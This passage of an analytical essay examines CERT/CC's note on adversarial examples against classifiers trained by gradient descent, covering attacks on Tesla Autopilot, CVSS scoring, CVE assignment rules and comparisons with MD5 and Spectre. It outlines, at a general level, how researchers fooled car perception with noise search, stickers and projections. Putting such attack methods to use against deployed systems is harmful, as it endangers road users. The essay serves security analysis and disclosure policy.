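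The researchers used a population search instead. It starts with 50 random noise patterns, tests each one on the car, and moves them all towards the best results so far. At a second per test, one round takes about a minute. After several rounds, the estimate for one dry image had risen from 0.01 to 0.82, above the example threshold of 0.25, and the wipers started. Nobody could reproduce the noise pixel by pixel in front of a real camera, so the researchers displayed simpler patterns on a screen near the car and used the car's responses to guide the search.

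The attacks took little computing, but the researchers had to do a lot of work before they could run them. They first had to break into the Autopilot computer, through a hole that Tesla later closed, and then work out how unfamiliar software stored its images so that they could insert their own. For the lane attack, Jing and colleagues had to find the right images in the graphics processor's memory, in a program with no published source code. Tesla said the 2019 report had taken "an extraordinary amount of time, effort, and skill", but this praise covered the whole report, including the remote control of the steering.

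The attacker has to do most of this work only once. Jing and colleagues assume that the attacker has a car of the same model to experiment on. The finished stickers can then mislead other cars without any break-in. The researchers' method also automates the search for markings, which would otherwise require moving stickers by hand and driving past them repeatedly.

Nassi's projections needed almost no computing. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the only technical requirement is that the picture be bright and sharp enough for the car to detect.

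The range in the note therefore seems about right for computing time. But a company that read "seconds" as an estimate of how soon a stranger could fool its product would be far too pessimistic in some cases, and for the projector, time is the wrong resource to worry about. The note does warn that the amount of interaction an attacker needs "is not always clear".

### Reliability outside the laboratory

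Low cost matters less if the attacks usually fail. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that attacks on machine learning are brittle and have high failure rates. They say researchers often assume that attackers have the access they need, and ignore obstacles such as changing light, noisy data and additional sensors. For example, an army might paint a pattern on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from image recognition software, but the attack could fail if the software detects the launcher in a single frame, from one angle with the wrong shading. Lohn and Hoffman consider such attacks more useful as warnings than as weapons.

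Some of the evidence behind CERT/CC's examples supports Lohn and Hoffman. The audio clips failed when played through a loudspeaker, and the patches that hid a lane line were too obvious. But the eyeglass frames worked when people wore them in front of cameras, and Jing and colleagues report that unobtrusive markings misled a real Model S. Lohn and Hoffman argue from examples and don't count real attacks, so their brief doesn't show how often an attack of this kind would work today.

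Brittleness offers less protection when the attacker has to succeed only once than when he has to succeed every time. The missile launcher has to stay hidden in every frame. If a disguise works in 80% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it survives ten frames is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An intruder who wants a door camera to mistake him for an employee needs only one success. If each attempt works 20% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody stops him after the first failures, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Successive video frames look alike, so the real figures would be different, but the contrast would remain. Road stickers are more like the door camera example, because many cars may pass them.

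Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, complained that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Without a specific concern, it is also hard to say how severe the flaw in VU#425163 is, because severity depends on who is attacking which system and why.

### Why the displayed 0 means "not scored"

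The metric names in the note's blank vector come from CVSS version 2. One is "Au", for authentication, where version 3.1 has "privileges required".

In CVSS version 2, an analyst can produce a real base score of 0 by entering "none" for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The score is then 0 however easy the attack is, because the formula multiplies everything by zero. But the vector would end in C:N/I:N/A:N instead of the dashes that an empty form leaves, and CERT/CC is very unlikely to have entered those values in a note that describes a car steering into the wrong lane.

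The table also shows 0 for the temporal and environmental scores, which are adjusted versions of the base score. Every adjustment is marked "ND", for "not defined", so both scores equal the base score of 0.

Anyone who sorted CERT/CC's notes by severity would find VU#425163 at the bottom.

### Scoring the flaw with CVSS 3.1

Spring and colleagues tried to work out the missing score at the workshop in October 2020. They used CVSS 3.1, then the current version, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. The analyst chooses a value for each of eight metrics, with the "reasonable worst case" in mind. Spring and colleagues recognized that "reasonable" is hard to define for an algorithm that people can use for almost anything, but they went ahead.

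The first four metrics describe how easy the attack is. Spring and colleagues thought an attacker could plausibly reach some classifier over a network, automate the attack, submit inputs without logging in, and succeed without any action by the user. They therefore chose the most dangerous value for each metric.

The other four describe the damage:

- Scope is "changed" if the attack spreads from the flawed component to other parts of the system. They chose this value because fooling a classifier can change the behaviour of the car or robot that contains it.
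- Integrity is "high", because Kumar and colleagues class this kind of misclassification as a failure of integrity.
- Availability is "high" as well, because a Tesla that changes lanes at the wrong moment could crash.
- Confidentiality is "none". They set it aside to show that it makes no difference to the result.

The same flaw looks very different in a program that sorts photographs into folders on a user's computer. The attacker has to get an altered photograph onto that computer, so the attack is local. He doesn't know which model the program uses, so the attack complexity is high. He needs no account, but the user has to import the picture. If the attack succeeds, the program puts a picture of a cat in the folder for dogs. No data leaks, the program keeps working, and no other program is affected.

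CVSS gives each value a number:

| Metric | The algorithm, worst case | The photo sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Local (0.55) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | High (0.44) |
| Privileges required | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| User interaction | None (0.85) | Required (0.62) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | None (0) | None (0) |
| Integrity | High (0.56) | Low (0.22) |
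| Availability | High (0.56) | None (0) |

For the algorithm, the formula first combines the three kinds of damage:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.806

When the scope has changed, this number d goes into a longer expression:

impact = 7.52 × (d − 0.029) − 3.25 × (d − 0.02)^15 ≈ 5.76

The ease of attack is a product:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The changed scope also adds 8% to the total, giving 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89), or about 10.42. CVSS caps the base score at 10.0, which is also the base score of the Microsoft flaw in Dormann's note.

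The photo sorter's scope is unchanged, which makes the formula simpler:

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.05

The sum is 2.46. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 2.5.

### Is CVSS at fault?

Spring and colleagues thought that 10.0 was probably not a reasonable score. It could mean that the flaw is exceptionally bad or that CVSS is unsuited to flaws of this kind, and they leaned towards the second explanation. They pointed to similar complaints about using CVSS for industrial control systems, medical devices and robots.

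CVSS handles the note's examples awkwardly. It has only two values for attack complexity and no metric for how often an attack works. An attack that succeeds in 1,000 cases out of 1,000 can therefore get the same score as one that succeeds in one out of ten. None of the four attack vectors describes a sticker that a camera captures from a distance. The damage metrics cover harm to information and computers, so Spring and colleagues had to enter a car crash as a loss of availability, which gives it the same weight as a web server that stops responding.

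These faults don't explain why the algorithm scored 10.0. Each value that Spring and colleagues chose is defensible for some system, but they took the network attack from one kind of system and the crash from another. A score for the Tesla stickers alone would be lower. The attack vector is "physical", the closest one, with a value of 0.2. The complexity is high, since the right car has to come along, and the driver has to have switched on Autosteer. With the same damage as before, exploitability falls to 0.38 and the base score to 6.7. An analyst could argue about some of these choices, but 6.7 seems much more sensible for an attack that could kill someone and that nobody can carry out remotely.

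So the problem probably comes mostly from asking for one score for an algorithm. CVSS gives usable scores for the car and the photo sorter, and any other formula would have the same difficulty if it had to assume the worst possible use of gradient descent. Spring and colleagues found a similar problem with trained models, even though these are far more specific than algorithms. A popular model can end up in many different products, so they expected most flaws in models to score above 9.0 as well. They recommend a stakeholder-specific scheme instead, which avoids the problem by letting the priority depend on who is deciding.

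A score for an algorithm could mean a few things, none of them very useful:

- It could be the highest score among all the systems that use the algorithm. For a widely used algorithm this will nearly always be close to 10, so it wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix first.
- It could be an average over those systems, but nobody has a list of them.
- It could be a range. For this flaw, the range would be at least 2.5 to 6.7 on the examples here, which is honest but too wide to sort by.

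CVSS's environmental metrics partly address this by letting a system's owner replace each base value with one that fits their circumstances. The owner of the photo sorter could lower its score from 10.0 to 2.5. But they would first need to know that the program contains a classifier trained by gradient descent, and CERT/CC warns in the same note that vendors tend not to disclose which machine-learning algorithms they use.

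## Vulnerability or weakness: how to classify a flaw in an algorithm

CVSS scores vulnerabilities, and VU#425163 doesn't describe one, so CVSS may handle it badly. In security, a vulnerability is a particular flaw in a particular thing, while a weakness is a general type of mistake. For example, the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, is a weakness, but a buffer overflow in one version of one web server is a vulnerability.

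CERT/CC calls the misclassification problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm". Under CERT/CC's own definition, that means it must let someone violate a security policy, which may be an implicit one. The note doesn't explain how its subject meets this definition, but Spring and colleagues supplied most of an argument seven months later. It goes roughly like this:

1. People who deploy a classifier rely on it to make no more than a certain share of mistakes, and this limit is an implicit security policy.
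2. An attacker who influences the inputs can push the share of mistakes far above the limit.
3. The attacker can therefore violate an implicit security policy, so the conditions that allow the attack are a vulnerability.

The claim about attackers is the easiest to defend. Small changes to the input raised the error rate of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network from about 5% to 100%. The attacker does need some way to influence the inputs. A network that checks bottles on a closed production line is just as fragile, but only the factory's staff can put anything in front of its camera.

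### Is an error rate a security policy?

Most security policies describe something that must never happen, such as a stranger reading your email, so one breach violates them. A policy that sets an error rate allows some failures, so a single failure is little evidence that the policy was violated.

Suppose a company's door camera mistakenly admits one stranger in 1,000, and 20,000 strangers walk up to it in a year. About 20 of them get in. Then a burglar puts on printed eyeglass frames and gets in on his first attempt, raising the count to 21. The yearly count would vary by four or five through chance alone, so nobody monitoring the error rate would notice him. If the policy is a limit on the camera's average error rate, the burglar has hardly affected that rate.

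But the company presumably wants no stranger to be able to raise his own chance of getting in above 1 in 1,000, and the burglar has raised his to nearly 1. Banks already rely on policies of this kind. A thief who gets three guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success, and everyone would call a trick that raised it to 1 in 2 a vulnerability. So an error rate can be a security policy if it limits the chance of success a person can achieve by trying.

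Companies rarely state such a limit, because the usual accuracy tests measure the average over ordinary inputs. An analyst therefore has to guess what the limit would have been. Spring and colleagues propose false positive and false negative rates as a possible policy, but admit that analysts may find it hard to reason about policies involving probabilities.

Some policies limit errors for reasons unrelated to security. Spring and colleagues therefore leave fairness out of their analysis, although a program that wrongly rejects more women than men may well violate such a policy. Errors become a security matter when someone causes them on purpose and uses them to do harm. The photo sorter from the CVSS example is a borderline case at best. Its owner wants the cats in the cat folder, but an attacker gains almost nothing by getting a cat into the dog folder.

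The word "implicit" also makes CERT/CC's definition very broad. The definition needs the word because few people write down that a web server shouldn't run strangers' programs. However, an analyst can use it to call almost any disappointing behaviour a policy violation. A company that knows how easy neural networks are to fool, and still uses one to control its front door, has arguably accepted the risk, much as a homeowner with an ordinary lock accepts that some people can pick it. In March 2020 many buyers probably didn't know how easy the networks were to fool, which is the best reason for saying that the attacks violated their expectations.

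### From a fooled system to a flawed algorithm

The argument therefore works for some deployed systems, such as the door camera, but not for others. CERT/CC claims more than this, because it places the vulnerability in the algorithm.

Spring and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that placement. They write that vulnerabilities arise where a system meets its environment, and borrow an example from a talk by Householder, one of the note's authors. Before aeroplanes were invented, buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities. Similarly, machine-learning systems were not vulnerable to stickers on stop signs until people used those systems in self-driving cars. If a vulnerability depends on where people use a system, it is hard to see how gradient descent could have one by itself.

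There is a precedent for finding vulnerabilities in algorithms, since cryptographers have done so for decades. Spring and colleagues mention the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher in which cryptanalysts found flaws in the early 1990s. Every protocol that used DES inherited them. But a cipher is designed to keep a message secret from anyone without the key, so it has a security policy wherever people use it. Gradient descent is designed only to lower the average loss, so a successful attack on the network doesn't show that gradient descent failed to do what it was designed for.

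### Two scales

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities on two independent scales. One runs from the particular to the general:

- An instance is one computer or service with the flaw, such as a single company's unpatched mail server.
- A product-level vulnerability is the flaw in the mail software itself. CVE IDs and VU# numbers normally refer to flaws at this level.
- A category is a type of flaw. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists such types in a hierarchy under ten broad headings, and any number of CVE IDs can be examples of one CWE entry.

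The other scale measures how abstract the flawed thing is:

| Level | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A Linux computer on which any user can overwrite the system's programs | The settings on that computer |
| Implementation | A buffer overflow in the machine-learning library TensorFlow (CVE-2018-10055) | TensorFlow's code |
| Protocol | A flaw in Bluetooth (CVE-2019-9506) | The standard and the devices that follow it |
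| Algorithm | The flaws in DES | The protocols that use DES |

It isn't always obvious how to classify a flaw. Spring and colleagues give CVE-2020-0796, the Microsoft flaw in Dormann's note, as another example of a protocol vulnerability, which by their definition affects every implementation of the protocol. But Dormann listed only Microsoft, which suggests an implementation flaw.

VU#425163 belongs at the algorithm level of the second scale because CERT/CC put it there. Its place on the first scale is harder to settle. The VU# number suggests a product, and Spring and colleagues mostly treat it as one. They argue that distinct algorithms should get distinct CVE IDs even if they have the same type of flaw, just as two web browsers get separate IDs for their own buffer overflows. On this view, decision trees and support vector machines would also need IDs.

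The note is closer to a category. CERT/CC defined the note's scope as two of the eleven kinds of attack in the taxonomy by Kumar and colleagues, and Spring and colleagues write that those eleven kinds are best understood as candidates for new CWE entries. By their reasoning, the note covers two candidate categories, restricted to one training method.

MITRE already had an entry for one of these flaws, CWE-1039, "Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations". Spring and colleagues match it to the perturbation attacks in the taxonomy and conclude that at least ten more entries are needed. The name of CWE-1039 doesn't mention gradient descent. It places the fault in a recognition system that doesn't cope with altered inputs, so the entry can also apply to a decision tree. This fits the evidence better than the title of VU#425163.

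The labels "vulnerability" and "weakness" don't exclude each other, because a specific algorithm can be an example of the weakness CWE-1039. If gradient descent counts as a product, VU#425163 describes a CWE-1039 vulnerability. Otherwise, the note is mostly a longer version of CWE-1039 with a formal definition and some advice.

### What the 2020 CVE rules allowed

CERT/CC is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could have tried to give its own note a CVE ID. Spring and colleagues checked whether the rules would have supported this. Version 3.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) had taken effect on 5 March, two weeks before the note came out. The exact verbs in these rules matter because they distinguish what a CNA must do from what it should or may do.

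**Whether it is a vulnerability.** The CVE Program had no strict definition and left most decisions to the CNAs, with three pieces of guidance:

- Under rule 7.1.1, a CNA must accept an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner does. Nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody could settle the question this way.
- Under rule 7.1.2, a CNA should treat an issue as a vulnerability if it determines that the issue violates a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues apply their argument about error rates here.
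- Under rule 7.1.3, a CNA may treat a newly reported vulnerability as one if it has a negative impact. Spring and colleagues found this harder, since some systems would suffer no harm to their security, but they thought it likely that others would.

They rested their case on the last two rules and the CNA's own discretion.

Rule 7.2.5 determines how many CVE IDs to assign when products are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of another product. If there is a secure way to use it, each implementation that uses it insecurely needs its own ID; otherwise, the CNA must assign a single ID for all of them. Spring and colleagues compare gradient descent with floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions. Floating-point arithmetic has well-known errors that can lead to security flaws, but programmers know how to avoid them, so IDs are assigned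 to the programs that fail to do so. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so they concluded that the rule required one ID.

This is the weakest step in their reading. A company can use gradient descent safely if no attacker can reach the model's inputs, as on the bottling line, which could count as a secure way to use it. Researchers have since proved that plain gradient descent finds robust networks on some artificial data. This makes "there is no option" a strong claim, although it doesn't give engineers a secure method for real products. Under rule 7.2.5, a CNA that is uncertain whether a secure option exists should prefer separate IDs for each known vulnerable codebase.

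Spring and colleagues also set aside rule 7.2.4, which covers one flaw that affects several products, because products that use the same algorithm may not share any code. But part of rule 7.2.4 covers exactly that situation and requires the CNA to assign different IDs. Rule 7.2.5 probably takes priority, since the CVE Program makes an exception for products affected through another product's functionality. That exception applies only if gradient descent is a "product". The CVE Program described the term as broad and gave standards, programming interfaces and protocols as examples. It didn't mention algorithms, but an existing CVE ID for the cryptographic algorithm MD5 suggests that they can qualify.

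The remaining requirements for assigning a CVE ID were easy to meet. The flaw was public, had no ID yet, and fell within CERT/CC's coordination work. Rule 7.4.6 lets a CNA assign IDs for products that it doesn't own and that customers control, which describes most systems trained with gradient descent. Rule 7.4.8 says CNAs should not consider factors outside the rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 "deserves a CVE ID".

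"Deserves" is a little too strong, because the key rules contain "should" and "may". CERT/CC could have assigned a CVE ID but broke no rule by not assigning one. The analysis also stops before section 8, which required every CVE entry to name an affected product and the affected or fixed versions. CERT/CC might have written "gradient descent, all versions", but that probably wouldn't have told anyone which of their systems had the flaw.

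### Why some analysts preferred a weakness

Spring and colleagues discussed the question with CERT/CC's analysts. Several people in that discussion thought that VU#425163 and similar issues might be better treated as a category, such as a CWE entry. Besides the lack of an owner, they gave two main reasons.

One concern was that systems differ in how far attackers can control their inputs, so knowing that a product contains a network trained by gradient descent doesn't tell you whether anyone can exploit it. This is also true of ordinary software. A flaw in a web server gets a CVE ID even though some copies of the server run on computers that no outsider can reach. But the concern carries more weight for neural networks, because many of them never receive input from strangers, while web servers are built to take it.

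A weakness entry avoids the difficulty. According to Spring and colleagues, the CWE specification is ambiguous about whether a program still matches a weakness if the flaw can't do harm, for example because the faulty code can never run. They were content to leave this unresolved, since programmers should avoid fragile patterns anyway. The same reasoning could apply to a neural network that attackers can't reach.

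The analysts' other, practical reason was that many organisations require their staff to fix flaws with CVE IDs in a timely manner, but the only known fix for VU#425163 "basically boils down to defense-in-depth". If gradient descent had a CVE ID, an organisation with a 30-day limit would be in breach on day 31 for every neural network it ran, with no update to install.

That is a good argument about which list would be more useful, but it doesn't establish what the flaw is, because a vulnerability doesn't become a weakness when nobody can fix it. It also looks like one of the outside considerations that CNAs were to ignore under rule 7.4.8.

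Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. They found that the rules favoured assigning an ID but that at least some professional analysts disagreed, and they didn't know whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

They also explored assigning CVE IDs to trained models instead. Their example is a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular programs for detecting people in images. A trained model can have a version number and stay available for years, so it is much more like a product than an algorithm is. The advice could also be more useful, such as requiring uniforms at a site or switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

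The drawback is the number of IDs. Spring and colleagues thought that every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would come with at least one open CVE ID. Yet they estimated no more than several hundred new IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs in 2019. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an ID for every released model, unless CNAs counted only the popular ones.

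### Classifier flaws in single products

Flaws in individual classifiers are easier to classify, and there were already some on the books when the workshop paper came out.

CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which scores incoming emails to filter out malicious ones. It put the scores in the email headers, the technical information that accompanies a message. An attacker could collect these scores, train a copy of the classifier on them, and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that get better scores.

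CVE-2019-8760 concerns Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when it recognises the owner's face. A three-dimensional model built to look like the owner could unlock the phone. Spring and colleagues report that Apple's fix was "improving Face ID machine learning models" and that Apple released no details.

CERT/CC's 2019 note VU#489481 covers Cylance antivirus products that used machine learning to recognise malicious files. An attacker could get a malicious file past them by adding material from a harmless file to the end, and the malicious part would still work. This is a large change, so it doesn't fit the formal statement in VU#425163 if ε has to be small. The attacker doesn't need to keep the change small, though, because nobody looks at a program file to check that it resembles the original.

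All three flaws are in named security products with identifiable owners. The purpose of each product makes its security policy clear, so nobody has to derive an implicit one from an error rate. Apple's product, for example, is supposed to keep strangers out of a phone. The owners could also address the flaws. Proofpoint could hide the scores, Apple retrained its models, and Cylance could change how it scored files.

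These changes don't make the underlying classifiers robust. Apple's retraining presumably stopped the model heads the researchers used, but nobody outside Apple can tell how much harder it made the next attack. The retraining may have been a mitigation rather than a fix.

The Face ID case also counts against giving gradient descent a single CVE ID. Under the 2020 rules, every flaw that depended on gradient descent would have to share that ID, so Apple would have had to mark it as fixed for Face ID while it stayed open for everyone else. The CVE Program expected separate IDs for flaws that people can fix separately, and Apple dealt with its flaw without anyone changing gradient descent, so Apple's own ID seems right. The best argument for the analysts' view is that the three product flaws are specific cases of the general problem, just as individual buffer overflows are specific cases of the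 buffer overflow category.

### Would the current rules change the answer?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first part describes an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. VU#425163 fits this part poorly because it describes the weakness but names no product that has it. The second part is CERT/CC's own definition, almost word for word, and the note fits it about as well as it did in 2020.

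Several of the rules would help someone who wanted an ID for the note:

- CNAs should assign an ID whether or not a fix is available, which answers the analysts' worry about flaws with no remedy.
- They must not decide on the basis of the type of technology alone, and artificial intelligence and machine learning are among the CVE Program's examples.
- They may treat changes in the world as a source of new vulnerabilities, such as faster computers that make an old cryptographic algorithm insecure. This is close to Householder's point about aeroplanes.
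- If they can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, they should err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

On the other hand, a CVE record must still identify at least one affected product, using information such as the supplier's name, the product's name and its versions. The rule about a single ID when no secure option exists also remains.

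The CVE Program has added a rule that matters more for classifiers used in security. Under it, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. The *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, from May 2025, gave a narrower example of an exception, a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to.

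A malware classifier is a very clear case of imperfect detection, so to get a CVE ID for the Cylance flaw today, its finder might have to argue that a detector is fundamentally ineffective if adding harmless material to a malicious file defeats it. Proofpoint's leaked scores could still qualify as a specific vulnerability. A flaw in Face ID would qualify more easily, because CNAs should accept a physical attack as a vulnerability when the product has a feature meant to resist it. It is less clear how the rule on physical attacks would apply to stickers on a road, because its examples involve theft, damage and access to the hardware, and the Tesla researchers' stickers never touched the car's electronics.

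The current rules would probably lead to CVE IDs for named products with fragile classifiers, at least outside malware and spam detection, and to a CWE entry for the weakness they share. CNAs should already use CWE to classify the flaws in their records. A CVE ID for VU#425163 itself looks a little harder to justify than in 2020, mainly because of the first part of the definition.

The CVE Program (2025) has found AI flaws difficult to define. In January 2025 its AI Working Group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on how to define them. By October, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs. It concentrated on problems such as prompt injection, in which text from an attacker overrides a language model's instructions, and bugs in the code that loads model files. The group told the Board that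 most issues arise in the applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Participants also discussed the need for precise guidance on telling vulnerabilities from weaknesses, a distinction that Spring and colleagues had struggled to make five years earlier.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes a similar position. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has some interest in keeping them off the CVE list. That view fits the earlier argument that whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on where people use the system. It fits Face ID less well, because Apple fixed that flaw by changing the models.

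Another option is to drop the word "vulnerability". In 2024, Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a disclosure process for "flaws" in AI models, by which they meant unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. There can be a flaw without an attacker or a security policy, so the photo sorter could have one. But somebody has to state what the model is for. Apple could do that for Face ID, but all anyone could say of gradient descent is that it should reduce the loss.

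## Publishing a note when there is no vendor to notify

CERT/CC's usual process depends on someone being responsible for the flawed product. Its handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, has three steps, which are gathering information, sharing it and disclosing the flaw. None of them worked normally for VU#425163.

CERT/CC did not need to gather information from the finders, because they had already published it. Spring and colleagues cite researcher Nicholas Carlini's widely followed list, which had collected over 1,900 papers since 2014. They expected the people who wrote such papers to be confused if the flaw got a CVE ID, and to ask why anyone wanted one now.

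Sharing the information privately made little sense, since it was already public. CERT/CC also had no way to find the affected vendors, because nobody keeps a list of which products use which algorithms. Some companies might oppose such a list. Spring and colleagues expected vendors to object that a CVE ID could reveal which algorithm a product contains, and that this choice is intellectual property. They thought the objection would be less likely to succeed under laws with a strong right to an explanation, such as the European Union's data protection regulation.

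With no vendor to notify, CERT/CC could only disclose the flaw, which was already public. It could still reach a new audience, mainly security staff who read vulnerability notes but not machine-learning papers.

CERT/CC advises in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that a reporter who can't find a vendor contact may publish alone or ask a coordinator for help, and it notes that hard-to-reach vendors often become easier to reach once a flaw is public. But publicity has this effect because the vendor sees its own name. A company that sells door cameras with a supplier's classifier may not know that its product contains anything trained by gradient descent.

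CERT/CC could still have contacted Tesla, which the note mentions, or Google, which publishes the TensorFlow library. But Tesla had already commented publicly on the stickers, and Google's researchers had written some of the best-known papers on adversarial examples. TensorFlow's gradient descent code also worked as intended, so Google had nothing to patch.

### Who owns gradient descent?

Spring and colleagues looked for an owner of gradient descent. A patent would identify one, but they point out that a company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose but not an algorithm like logistic regression. A standards body can also act as the owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, has a specification for MD5, but no such body maintains gradient descent. The researchers who first described the method are the closest thing to a vendor,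 but the basic stochastic version for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s, and it would be odd to expect its inventors to maintain it.

Spring and colleagues were not too worried about having no vendor to notify, because people also find vulnerabilities in abandoned software. The comparison is limited, because users of an abandoned program can at least tell that they have it and can usually switch to something else. Spring and colleagues wrote that they hadn't resolved the ownership question to their satisfaction.

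If the IETF had maintained a specification for gradient descent, it could have confirmed the flaw and warned people, but it couldn't have published a corrected version because nobody knew how to write one. Two earlier cases suggest that the lack of a corrected version was a bigger obstacle than the lack of an owner.

### MD5 in 2008

MD5 turns a file of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint. In 2008, some certification authorities, the companies that vouch for secure websites, still relied on it. An authority signs a certificate for each website, and browsers trust the signature. The signature covers only the fingerprint, so it is equally valid on any other certificate with the same fingerprint.

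In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) described how they prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, an ordinary one for a website and one that would let its holder act as a certification authority. They had a commercial authority sign the ordinary one and copied the signature onto the other, which let them impersonate any secure website. They used a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and spent $657 on certificates.

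They presented the attack on 30 December, and CERT/CC published a vulnerability note the next day. CERT/CC's *MD5 vulnerable to collision attacks* (2008) is a close relative of the machine-learning note:

- It concerns an algorithm, and the flaw was old news to specialists. Researchers had described a weakness in MD5 in 1996 and produced actual collisions, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint, in 2004.
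- Under "Solution", CERT/CC wrote that it was "currently unaware of a practical solution", almost the same words as in 2020.
- The CVSS table contains the same 0 and the same blank vector.

The MD5 note also differed from the 2020 one. CERT/CC credited twelve researchers by name and added that there were others, so it could have credited some of the finders in 2020 too. It listed three vendors, Microsoft, Mozilla and Verisign, all with the status "Unknown". It also told everyone to stop using MD5, right after saying that it knew of no practical solution.

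People could follow that advice because SHA-1 was a widespread alternative and SHA-2 was becoming available, although Sotirov and colleagues warned that SHA-1 would probably fail too. Verisign, which owned the brand that had signed the certificate, stopped using MD5 for that brand as soon as the attack became public. By June 2009 the major certificate authorities had moved away from MD5. A fairly small number of companies could end the attack on website certificates without anyone repairing MD5.

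The equivalent advice in 2020 would have been "do not use gradient descent", which few companies could have followed.

The researchers who found the MD5 attack also did some of the coordination themselves. They contacted browser makers, withheld key details of their method until March 2009 to give certificate authorities time, and released their code only in June. Microsoft (2008) told its customers that the disclosure didn't significantly increase their risk because the researchers had not published the cryptographic background. By 2020, the attack methods covered by VU#425163 were already public, and the note links to attack software.

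The MD5 flaw received a CVE ID, CVE-2004-2761, within a week of the note, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009). Intruder's *CVE-2004-2761* lists the affected product as "ietf:md5", with the standards body in the vendor's place.

### Spectre and Meltdown in 2018

Processors save time by starting on work before they know whether a program will need it. If they guess wrong, they throw the results away, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. An attacker's program can time its memory reads to work out secrets it has no permission to see. Spectre and Meltdown are two versions of this attack. As with gradient descent, the problem came from a technique that a whole industry used.

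CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), by contrast, had identifiable vendors to contact. It lists 46 vendors, of which 36 are "Affected", three "Not Affected" and seven "Unknown". It has three CVE IDs and has gone through 231 revisions.

CERT/CC's advice on Meltdown and Spectre changed. WinBuzz's *CERT Meltdown and Spectre CPU Security Flaw* quotes an early version in which CERT/CC said that fully removing the vulnerability required replacing the processor. In the current version, CERT/CC calls it impractical to replace processors in systems already in use and recommends software updates that reduce the danger, though they often slow systems somewhat. A note can therefore be useful without a complete fix, but it helps a lot if Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers can each ship a partial fix.

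In May 2018 CERT/CC published a follow-up, *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks*. Like the title of the 2020 note on machine learning, its title has a technique where the product's name would usually be. The 2018 wording, "may be vulnerable", is more careful than the "are vulnerable" of 2020.

CERT/CC didn't coordinate the early response to Spectre and Meltdown. The chip designer ARM learned of the flaws in June 2017 and told some customers within ten days, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The US government's cybersecurity centre heard about them on 3 January 2018, the day they became public, according to CISA's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*. Art Manion, a senior vulnerability analyst at CERT/CC, told Defense One (2018) that CERT/CC had no advance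 notice either and that it would have suggested informing more hardware vendors. He still called the response "reasonably successful", according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

The companies involved therefore had about half a year to prepare in private, and CERT/CC then kept a public directory of who was affected. CERT/CC could do neither for gradient descent. It might have invited vendors to list themselves in a directory, but a company had little to gain from being the first to list itself as "Affected".

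### Two habits of publication

If the note had concerned a product, CERT/CC would also have faced a disagreement about whether to notify the vendor before publishing. Security researchers usually tell the vendor first and publish after it has had time to prepare a fix. Spring and colleagues describe machine-learning researchers as working under a "zero notification paradigm", publishing attacks without warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. Some security researchers also do this on principle, but most security communities don't consider it normal.

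Spring and colleagues thought it almost certain that someone would post an attack on a widely used product online, that it would get a CVE ID overnight, and that the vendor would learn about it at the same time as the attackers. They didn't predict who would give way in the resulting clash. Academic researchers are under heavy pressure to share results quickly and may not agree to wait.

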